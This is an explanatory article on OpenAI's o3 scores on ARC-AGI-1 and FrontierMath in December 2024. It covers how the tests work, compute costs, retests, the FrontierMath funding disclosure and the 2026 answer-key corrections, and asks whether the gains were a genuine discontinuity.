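# OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath: the sudden benchmark gains of December 2024 and whether they were a discontinuity

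## The two tests, reasoning models and what would count as a jump

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a language model that scored 75.7% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached 5% earlier that year. OpenAI also reported that o3 solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of them.

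OpenAI never released the version of o3 that earned these scores. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that maintains ARC-AGI, now calls it o3-preview, because OpenAI released a different model as o3 in April 2025. The scores were so far above those of earlier models that they look like a break in the pace of AI progress. Whether they were one depends partly on how the tests work.

### ARC-AGI-1

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the test in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented task of this kind, in which letters stand for colours and dots for black cells:

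```
Pair 1            Pair 2              Pair 3          New grid
B . .             G . R               . . .           B . G
. R .  ->  B B    . R .  ->  R R R    . Y .  ->  Y    G G .  ->  ?
. . B             R . .               . . .           . B G
```

The rule is to find the colour that fills the most cells and draw a row of that many cells in that colour, so the answer is four green cells. The solver must choose the size of the output grid as well as its contents, and only an exact match counts, so a row of three or five would score zero. Real tasks use up to ten colours, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and show 3.3 example pairs on average. Chollet originally allowed three tries at each new grid, but the competition rules that Chollet, Knoop and colleagues describe in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) allow two.

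According to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a typical person can solve most of these puzzles without training. Chollet argues that a person's skill at chess is evidence of a general ability to learn, because the person must have learned the game. The same skill in a program is not, because its developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Schematically, it is skill multiplied by the difficulty of the generalization, divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. ARC-AGI-1 is designed to keep that sum small. Every task has its own rule, and the tasks assume only knowledge close to what humans are born with, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

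Chollet also wanted tasks that would be hard to mass-produce for practice, but this part of the design worked less well. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a team from MIT and Cornell did better after training on 400,000 synthetic ARC-style tasks. A high score can therefore partly reflect practice, which Chollet meant to exclude.

The test has several sets of tasks, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which set it came from. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* lists 400 training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks, all of which anyone can download, so they may end up in a model's training data. The yearly competition is scored on a private set of 100 tasks. Commercial models cannot take this test. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that o3 needs an internet connection to OpenAI, which the competition's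 servers do not provide. ARC Prize added a semi-private set of another 100 tasks for commercial models in mid-2024. It does not publish these tasks, but they pass through a company's servers during a test, so they are less well protected than the private set.

Models tend to do worse on the semi-private set than on the public one. GPT-4o scored 9% on the public set and 5% on the semi-private set, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and 14%. Leaked public tasks or a harder semi-private set could explain the gap.

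### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians and introduced it in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of original, unpublished problems that are hard for people too, typically taking a specialist hours or days. One sample problem asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure.

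Every answer is something a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression, and is large or complex enough that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current procedure, in which the model may reason and run Python code using up to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and then submits a short function that returns the answer. This makes grading easy and objective, but nobody grades a proof, so a model that reaches the right answer by a well-founded hunch gets full credit.

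The original FrontierMath problems fall into three tiers, ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Galois' *o3, Frontier Math, and the Future of Mathematics* puts Tier 1 at about the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The overall score combines all three tiers, so a model could score 25% without solving any of the hardest problems. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

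To compare models with people, Epoch AI held a contest at MIT, described in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* Around forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 problems. The average team scored below the 22% achieved by o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, but the teams' pooled answers scored higher than the model.

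### Reasoning models and test-time compute

GPT-4o and its predecessors learned mainly by predicting the next token of existing text, and by default they start answering almost immediately. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a checker rewards the successful attempts, and training makes similar reasoning more likely.

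OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and said little about the method. ARC Prize guessed in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the reward came from automatic checks in mathematics and code, and from human labels elsewhere. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon gave outsiders a better view of how reasoning models could be trained. Its R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, while its sibling R1 also learned from labelled examples of reasoning. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero scored 14% on the semi-private set and R1 scored 15.8%.

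Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A model can use more of it by producing a longer chain of thought. The full version of o1, released in December 2024, has low, medium and high settings for this. On ARC's semi-private set, it scored 20.5% at the low setting, where it averaged about 7,000 tokens per task, 31% at medium with about 13,000 tokens, and 35% at high with about 22,000.

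The other way is to draw more samples, each a complete attempt at the task, and combine them. The simplest method is a majority vote, and Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) takes this to be how OpenAI got the best results out of its reasoning models. If the candidate answers are computer programs, a better method is to run each program on the example pairs and discard those that fail. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per ARC task, filtered them this way and reached 43%.

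Greenblatt's results and OpenAI's charts for o1 both show that more computation improves accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Each time computation increases by a fixed factor, accuracy rises by roughly the same amount. A reasoning model's score on a test therefore depends on how much computation it uses, and comparing scores without accounting for this can mislead badly.

### ARC-AGI-1 before o3

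The usual comparison sets o3-preview's 75.7% beside GPT-4o's 5%. A good deal happened in between, most of it in the second half of 2024.

| System | Public set | Semi-private set | Private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% | | |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 21% | 14% | |
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% | |
| o1, high setting | | 35% | |
| MIT and Cornell team | | 47.5% | |
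| Berman's program search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.5% | 53.6% | |
| Best single entry, 2024 competition | | | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of competition entries | | | 81% |

When o3 appeared, ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop circulated a list of scores that included 32% for o1 at its high setting; ARC Prize's later figure is 35%. The list mixed semi-private and public scores, with GPT-4o at its semi-private 5% and o1-preview at 21%, which matches its public score. Knoop also listed o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, at about 50% without naming a set.

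The most informative row is Jeremy Berman's. Berman, a startup founder, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python functions, tested each on the example pairs, kept the best and asked the model for variations on them, with up to 500 functions per task. This raised the semi-private score from 14% to 53.6% without changing the underlying model. So an ordinary 2024 model could already close much of the gap to o3-preview with the right harness, meaning the software around a model in a test. But this harness works only on tasks that come with examples for checking a program.

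ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the 81% as the private-set score of a large ensemble, which pools the answers of many low-compute entries. No single entry came near that score. Still, it suggests that low-compute methods could together already solve most of the test, and that ARC-AGI-1 was close to the end of its useful life with or without o3.

### Three meanings of discontinuity

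People who call a result discontinuous may mean a level shift, which is a one-off jump above the earlier trend line, after which progress can continue at the old rate. They may instead mean a slope change, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress and can happen without a jump. Or they may mean only that the result surprised forecasters, which can happen even on a smooth trend if the forecasters misjudged it.

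AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) provides a standard measure for level shifts, which is how many years early a result arrives given the previous rate of progress. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of 100 or more large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the new point clearly departs from a well-formed trend.

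Nuclear weapons were roughly 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, far beyond the ten-year threshold. Some events were both level shifts and slope changes. A superconductor found in 1987 came 140 years early, and the record temperature for superconductivity then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. AI has tended to fall short of the threshold. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of its trend, and the ratings of chess programs show no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. The threshold is high for a field that already moves fast, because ten years of progress at the previous rate is a very large gain.

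o3-preview's raw ARC-AGI-1 score meets the threshold for a jump. ARC Prize counts four years from GPT-3's 0% to GPT-4o's 5%, or 1.25 points a year. At that rate, rising another 70.7 points, to 75.7%, would have taken about 57 years, but it took less than one. This calculation assumes that percentage scores rise in a straight line, which they seldom do.

### Why a steady climb can look like a jump

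Scores on a test usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the ability of the model, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how steep the curve is. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Now let α be 1 and let ability rise in equal steps of 3, from 6 below the difficulty to 3 above it:

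| Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% |
| −3 | 5% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +3 | 95% |

The first step adds about 5 points and each of the next two adds 45, although ability rises by the same amount each time. The curve is even steeper when a test's tasks are similarly difficult, because models then begin to solve them at about the same time.

A test carries little information at the two flat ends of its curve. A model that scores under 2% on FrontierMath could be just short of the steep part or far below it, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their own method overrates the difficulty of new tests for this reason. At the top end, a test is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate models. ARC-AGI-1 is nearly saturated, according to *PotARCin* (2026).

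The same formula can convert the semi-private scores back into ability. With α at 1, ability rose 2.3 units from GPT-4o (5%) to o1 at its high setting (35%), and 1.8 units from there to o3-preview (75.7%). The second gain was smaller in ability, although it was larger in percentage points (41 against 30). This weakens the case for a jump at o3 in particular, but it does not show that progress was smooth over the year. Both gains came between GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and OpenAI's announcement of o3 on 20 December, 15 days after it released the full o1. ARC-AGI-1 alone also cannot show whether ability rose steadily, because these ability figures are only the test's own scores on another scale, and an independent estimate has to come from other tests.

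## o3 on ARC-AGI-1: the scores, their cost and Chollet's reading

ARC Prize tested o3-preview on the 100 tasks of the semi-private set and on the 400 public evaluation tasks. OpenAI chose two levels of computation, with 6 and 1,024 samples per task. ARC Prize reports these results for the semi-private set:

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
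| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

On the public set, the scores were 82.8% and 91.5%.

Both semi-private runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, but the larger run took about 170 times as many samples. This added 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase in computation. o1 had gained 14.5 points when its chain of thought grew from about 7,000 tokens to 22,000. Longer reasoning seems to raise scores more efficiently than more samples, although gains also get harder as a score nears 100%.

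A set of 100 tasks gives only a rough measurement. If the tasks are a random draw from all tasks of this kind, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 4.3 percentage points at 75.7% and 3.3 at 87.5%. The 95% interval for the lower score runs from about 67% to 84%. The gap of 41 points to o1 is more than six times its standard error, so luck with the tasks cannot account for it. But the set is too small to settle whether the larger run truly passed 85%, the threshold for the competition's $600,000 grand prize. (o3-preview was not eligible for the prize in any case.)

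Comparisons with people are also uncertain, because sources report different human scores. The news article *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* gives 84% as the typical human score, while *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites a measured average of 64% on the public evaluation set.

### Estimating the cost

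OpenAI had not put o3 on sale, so ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model. It has changed that price twice:

| Price used | Per million tokens | Smaller run, per task | Larger run, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| o1-pro, March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| o3-pro, December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

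The last figure is the cost of 57 million tokens at $80 per million. ARC Prize's table rounds the smaller run's cost down to $26 per task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. At the latest price, the smaller run therefore cost about 5 times as much as a person, and the larger one about 900 times.

ARC Prize's results table still mixes two of these prices. It lists the smaller run on the public set at $66,772 for 111 million tokens, based on the o1-pro price. ARC Prize reported $6,677 for this run in December 2024, and the o3-pro price would make it about $8,900. As a result, a public task appears to cost six times as much as a semi-private one ($167 against $26), although it used slightly fewer tokens.

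Whether the 75.7% was within the rules also depends on the price chosen. Interconnects notes that the public leaderboard allowed $10,000 for all 500 public and semi-private tasks. The two smaller runs together cost about $8,700 at the original price and would cost about $11,600 at the latest one. The larger run was far over the limit whichever price is used.

### Chollet's interpretation

Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". In his account, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs absorbed from human text, and a prompt leads it to retrieve one and apply it. This works on familiar tasks, but no stored program matches the rule in a new ARC task, so the model has to combine the pieces it knows into a new program. Chollet took o3-preview's score as evidence that it could do this, and described the change as qualitative.

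Chollet also denied that the scores came from brute force, arguing that GPT-4 could not have reached them with any amount of extra computation. Greenblatt's 43% with GPT-4o makes this less clear-cut, because extra computation greatly raised an older model's score. But Greenblatt could test programs on the examples, a check that o3-preview apparently did not use.

Chollet did not consider o3-preview to be artificial general intelligence (AGI). Even in the larger run, it failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find very easy. He expected it to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which was then unreleased, and thought a smart person would score over 95% without training. He would consider AGI achieved when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

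Chollet said he was speculating about how o3 worked. He suggested that the model searches through possible chains of thought while a second model evaluates them, much as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero searches through possible moves. He saw two weaknesses in such a system. First, a chain of thought is in ordinary language, so the system cannot run it like code to check whether it works, and the evaluating model may misjudge it on unfamiliar tasks. Second, the system would depend on examples of reasoning that human experts had labelled.

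### What OpenAI staff said, and the evidence from R1-Zero

OpenAI staff gave a simpler account of how o3 works. The forum post *o3* quotes the company's statement that "further scaling up RL [reinforcement learning] beyond o1" powers the model. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, reports that employees described o3 as just a model trained this way. Lambert also argues that the token counts can be explained without tree search, because a single chain of thought can hold 56,000 tokens and 1,024 such chains account for the total.

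In *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), an OpenAI employee who did not work on these models writes that o3 proposes a solution in its chain of thought, tests it there, and repeats this until something works, sometimes considering whether to give up and guess. If so, Chollet was right that o3 searches, but the search takes place within an ordinary chain of thought and needs no separate evaluator. OpenAI has not published the method, so this account relies on statements by its staff, though it fits the token counts. ARC Prize still listed o3-preview's method as "search + sampling" a month later.

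Chollet's point about human-labelled reasoning soon looked weaker. R1-Zero scored almost as well as R1 despite being trained without the human-labelled examples used for R1. ARC Prize concluded that human labels are unnecessary in fields where a program can check the answers, but that they help a model to reason across more fields. It also predicted that a scaled-up successor to R1-Zero could beat ARC-AGI-1 without human labels, though R1-Zero's score of 14% was much too low to prove that.

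### Was it only computation?

Melanie Mitchell at first objected that solving the tasks by brute force defeated the purpose of the test, since Chollet had wanted to reward efficient learning. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* she withdrew the term "brute force" because a trained model generates each attempt intelligently, and called the process "heuristic search" instead. She still objected to the amount of computation.

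Mitchell and Lambert suppose that OpenAI combined the samples by majority vote. If so, that would limit what brute force could achieve, because the model would have to produce the correct grid fairly often for it to be among the most common answers. A program checker, by contrast, could pick out a correct answer that appeared once in a thousand samples. The argument is strongest for the smaller run, which scored 75.7% with six samples per task.

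Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that it was a mistake to treat o3-preview's 87.5% as three months of progress. ARC Prize never tested o1 and o3-preview with the same amount of computation, so the scores do not show how much better the newer model was. Ord estimated that the cost of a given AI ability falls by a factor of about 4 a year, and that o3-preview's larger run cost about 1,000 times as much as a person. At that rate, closing the gap would take about five years, so he saw the 87.5% as an early look at what would be affordable in 2030.

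o1's scores give some idea of what it might have done with more computation, but not a precise one. The smaller o3-preview run used 15 times as many tokens as o1 at its high setting. If o1's score had kept rising at the average rate between its low and high settings, it would have reached about 70% with that many tokens. At the slower rate between its medium and high settings, it would have reached about 56%. o3-preview beat both figures, but each o1 score has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so neither projection is reliable.

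After ARC Prize raised its estimate of o3-preview's price tenfold in March 2025, Ord (2025) wrote that the model was barely above o1's trend and that training on ARC tasks could easily explain the difference. This conclusion depended on the o1-pro price, which ARC Prize has since stopped using. With the current estimate, the comparison is close to Ord's original one, in which o3-preview looked better than o1 for the money but the data were too limited to be sure.

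### Training on ARC tasks

ARC Prize marked o3-preview's scores as "tuned" because OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. ARC Prize did not test a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the training helped.

Chollet replied that the public training set is meant for training. OpenAI staff added that the tasks were a tiny fraction of the training data and that they did no further tuning for ARC on the final model. The evaluation tasks also have different rules and are harder than the training tasks. Practice on ARC tasks alone had not produced scores this high before. The MIT and Cornell team used far more practice tasks and reached 47.5%.

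These replies make it unlikely that training on the 300 tasks explains most of o3's score. But the comparison with o1 is still unfair because, according to Ord, o1 had no such tuning. A model can learn the format and the common types of rule from 300 examples, and this may explain some unknown part of the 41-point gap.

### Replication

In *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called the result a very impressive leap. He added that nobody could judge its significance without knowing how o3 worked and whether it had been trained on such problems, and that this judgement would have to wait for an open-source replication.

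ARC Prize verified the score itself, on tasks it had not published, and released data from the larger run for others to study. This is good evidence that o3-preview gave the answers OpenAI said it gave, but outsiders cannot learn from it how to build such a system. DeepSeek's R1 came closest in the following weeks, but it scored below even o1's low setting. o3-preview never went on sale, so nobody can repeat the original test.

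### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also produce the correct grid without finding the rule the puzzle's designer intended. Beger and colleagues, who include Mitchell, looked for such cases in ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the ARC format, with 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. They asked the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to give the output grid and state the rule in words, then compared the responses with people's answers from an earlier study.

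They then classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. Four annotators separately classified 192 of the rules and agreed with one another 84.8% of the time on average.

With text input, medium effort and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, o3's rule depended on which colour was "largest". o3 receives colours as digits, and the colour that mattered happened to have the higher digit in both examples, so recolouring the puzzle would break the rule.

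The gap between 27% and 7% is less certain than it looks. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids. On the extreme assumption that all of those were unintended, the human figure would be 26%. People referred to objects and shapes in their rules much more often than the models did, while the models tended to describe cells, rows and numbers. But people saw pictures while the models read digits, and nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts with digits.

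Text input may also have been the harder format in one respect. *Beating ARC the hard way* argues that most people could not solve the puzzles as rows of digits. But o3 did far worse with pictures than with text, getting 29.2% of the grids right even with Python, although it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles.

Beger and colleagues did not test o3-preview, and they note that the original ARC tasks may be more resistant to shortcuts. But their preliminary experiments on ARC-AGI-1 also found signs that models overfit to the digits. If the 27% applied to o3-preview, about 55% of its answers on the semi-private set would be correct for the intended reason, still well above o1's unadjusted 35%.

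### The April 2025 retest

ARC Prize published results for the released o3 on 22 April 2025, six days after its launch. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on the semi-private set. At medium effort, it returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the rest wrong, so the score could have been as high as 60%.

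OpenAI said that this model had less test-time compute available than o3-preview. The company had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, although the model had probably seen some of the public tasks online. The released o3 could also take images as input, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Because so much changed at once, no one can tell from the drop from 75.7% how much the ARC training or the extra computation had contributed to o3-preview's score.

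At high effort, the released o3 timed out or failed to respond on most tasks. It answered 37 of the 100 and got 82% of those right, or about 30 tasks. That percentage isn't directly comparable with o3-preview's similar scores, because the tasks o3 answered first were easier. Its accuracy fell as response times grew, and weaker models also tended to fail the tasks it never answered. If o3 had answered all 100, it could in principle have scored anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard.

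The critic Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, took the released o3's lower scores as a reason to distrust OpenAI's demonstrations. Those scores are a good reason not to assume the released model can match the December scores, but they are weak evidence against the December result, because ARC Prize was testing a different model with less computation. At medium effort, the released o3 still scored 18 points above o1's best score, without direct ARC training. Ord put this at around half of the original gain over o1, and was impressed by how much cheaper the released model was.

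### The fall in cost

In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* points out that a score of 88% had cost about $4,500 per task a year earlier. The price of a score at this level therefore fell by a factor of about 390 in one year, whereas Ord's estimate implied a factor of about 4. The $11.64 was still roughly twice what ARC Prize had paid people per task.

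Much of that fall comes from no longer needing 1,024 samples, an expensive way to gain 12 points. The six-sample run is a more sensible baseline. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher than that run for less than half the price, which is a large improvement for one year but much less dramatic than the comparison with the 1,024-sample run.

Lower scores have become cheap. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the company Poetiq scored over 40% on ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent per task, using an open model. o1 had cost $1.31 per task to score 35%. However, Poetiq's result is on public tasks, where scores tend to be higher. The Decoder also reports that AI labs now tune their systems to ARC's logic, so part of the fall in price may come from that tuning.

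## o3 on FrontierMath: the 25% claim, the retests and the corrected problems

Unlike the ARC-AGI-1 scores, OpenAI's FrontierMath score had no outside check. OpenAI ran the test with its own harness, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch took no part.

### What OpenAI claimed

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the score in the livestream that introduced o3. An article on BusinessGhana quotes him as saying that every model then available had "less than 2%" on FrontierMath, while o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the figures from OpenAI's chart as 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the previous best.

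OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3, about 10%, but the company did not explain why the two scores differed. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* relays a comment from Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, that OpenAI's high scores came from far longer reasoning than its customers could get. He added that the model often used the extra time to catch and correct its own mistakes. If the earlier models ran with ordinary amounts of computation, it is fairer to compare their 2% with o3's 10%, which makes the gain about fivefold instead of twelvefold.

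The mix of problems also affects what 25% means. Roughly a quarter of the problems were in Tier 1, half in Tier 2 and a quarter in Tier 3, so o3 could have scored about 25% by solving only Tier 1 problems. OpenAI did not say how many problems o3 solved in each tier, but Epoch AI later found that models solve more problems in the lower tiers, so Tier 1 problems very likely made up more than a quarter of those o3 solved.

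The mathematician Terence Tao had expected AI to be unable to solve the hardest problems for several years. He meant Tier 3, according to henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. o3's 25% score covered all three tiers, so it did not show his forecast to be wrong.

A problem's tier may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues this from its author's own tests, in which models did worse than their FrontierMath scores had suggested. The author attributed the difference mainly to the kind of problem, and less to OpenAI's methods for getting the most out of its models. Models can sometimes skip the hard part of a problem. When Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, models had solved three of its 50 problems, and henry reports that those solutions relied on correct assumptions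 that the models had not properly justified.

### Epoch AI's retest

Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI launched the model. The model scored about 10%.

| Test | Problems | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024, high computation | 180 | 25.2% | about 45 |
| OpenAI, December 2024, lower figure | 180 | about 10% | about 18 |
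| Epoch AI, April 2025, released o3 | 290 | about 10% | about 29 |

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI used the November 2024 version of the test, which had 180 problems. No whole number of problems out of 180 gives a score of 25.2%, so OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a slightly different set.

The model, the problems, the harness and the amount of computation all differed between OpenAI's high score and Epoch AI's. Luck with the problems is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which is about four times its standard error. Harder new problems cannot explain all of it either. If the 290 problems included all of the earlier 180, and o3 solved the same 45 but none of the new ones, it would still have scored 15.5%, which is above Epoch's result.

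Computation is a more likely cause, since OpenAI's own lower figure was already about 10%. Epoch AI's harness also limited the number of tokens a model could use. Epoch AI raised that limit tenfold in November 2025, to the present million, because models kept exceeding it. The released o3 had therefore worked with about 100,000 tokens, which is enough for one long chain of thought but not for dozens combined into one answer.

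The change of model may also have affected the results. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI tuned the released o3 for practical use and speed, and that Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, expected this to cause differences in benchmark results.

o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in January 2025, showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI measured 11%. OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini also contained a second, much lower score. With two models showing the same pattern, OpenAI's harness and its heavier use of computation probably explain much of the difference in both cases.

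So OpenAI's claim was probably accurate, but for a setup that nobody outside the company could use. The 10% score is a better guide to what customers got. Scores under ordinary conditions were still rising fast. Crouse (2025) reports in TechRepublic that o4-mini scored between 15% and 19% in Epoch AI's test. Five months earlier, no model had reached 2%.

### Who owned the problems

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot and that OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which form the core of FrontierMath. OpenAI owns these problems and has the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it was to receive only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the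 problems with anyone else.

None of this was public when Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. Epoch AI's contract required OpenAI's consent before any public mention of OpenAI's role. Epoch AI had asked for consent before the launch but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. On 20 December, the day OpenAI presented o3, Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but left out of the footnote who owned the problems and who could see the solutions.

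Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement either. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI has acknowledged that it should have done so more systematically. The Decoder, citing a forum post, reports that most contributors believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

The details came out in January 2025, after contributors and outside researchers complained. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start. He also said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but this agreement was only verbal.

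### Could the answers have leaked?

OpenAI therefore tested o3 largely or entirely on problems whose solutions it had. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on held-out problems. Epoch AI was still putting those problems together in January 2025, so they could not have been used to check the score in December.

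o3 clearly had not memorized the solutions, because it would then have scored far above 25% and gained little from extra reasoning. But a company can benefit from test problems without training on them, for example by using them to choose between training methods or to decide how to combine many samples into one answer. The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. There is no evidence that OpenAI used the problems for such purposes, but outsiders cannot check.

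Tests of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, provide some indirect evidence on whether leakage raised o3's score. Epoch AI ran the model twice on the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems. OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of these, and Epoch AI had withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of the two runs, including five of the withheld ones. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had, whereas leakage would tend to produce the opposite pattern. With only eight solved problems, though, the comparison could miss a modest advantage (if access made no difference, five or more of the eight would still be withheld problems about 18% of the time). The tests also involved a different model and harder problems, so they reduce the suspicion about o3 but don't remove it.

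Google had no access to the solutions, yet its Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Epoch AI's 290 problems under the larger token limit. So a model could score above 25% without seeing the answers. At most, leakage would have let OpenAI report such a score earlier than it otherwise could have.

### The 2026 corrections

FrontierMath's answer key also had errors. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. According to henry, OpenAI then found more errors in its own testing than anyone had expected, and Epoch AI began an audit. It used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The share rose to 42% after the human review.

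| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI released the corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. It had already fixed some errors. In January 2026 it found that its grading program had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, and it gave five OpenAI model configurations credit for that problem. It also fixed a public sample problem that was worded incorrectly. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as printed.

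Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that scores rose "across the board" while the ranking of models stayed much the same. Epoch recalculated scores for a selection of notable models. The announcement reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* mentions recent Claude Opus models, with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT Pro models to follow, but not o3. Epoch could not rescore the December result in any case, because it never had access to o3-preview.

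A rough calculation shows how much the errors could have mattered. Suppose that a model can never get credit for a flawed problem, and that flawed problems are otherwise no harder than the rest. If 42% of the problems are flawed, even a perfect model scores only 58%, and every true score is the reported score divided by 0.58:

| | Reported | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Best model before o3 | 2% | 3.4% |
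| o3, lower figure | 10% | 17% |
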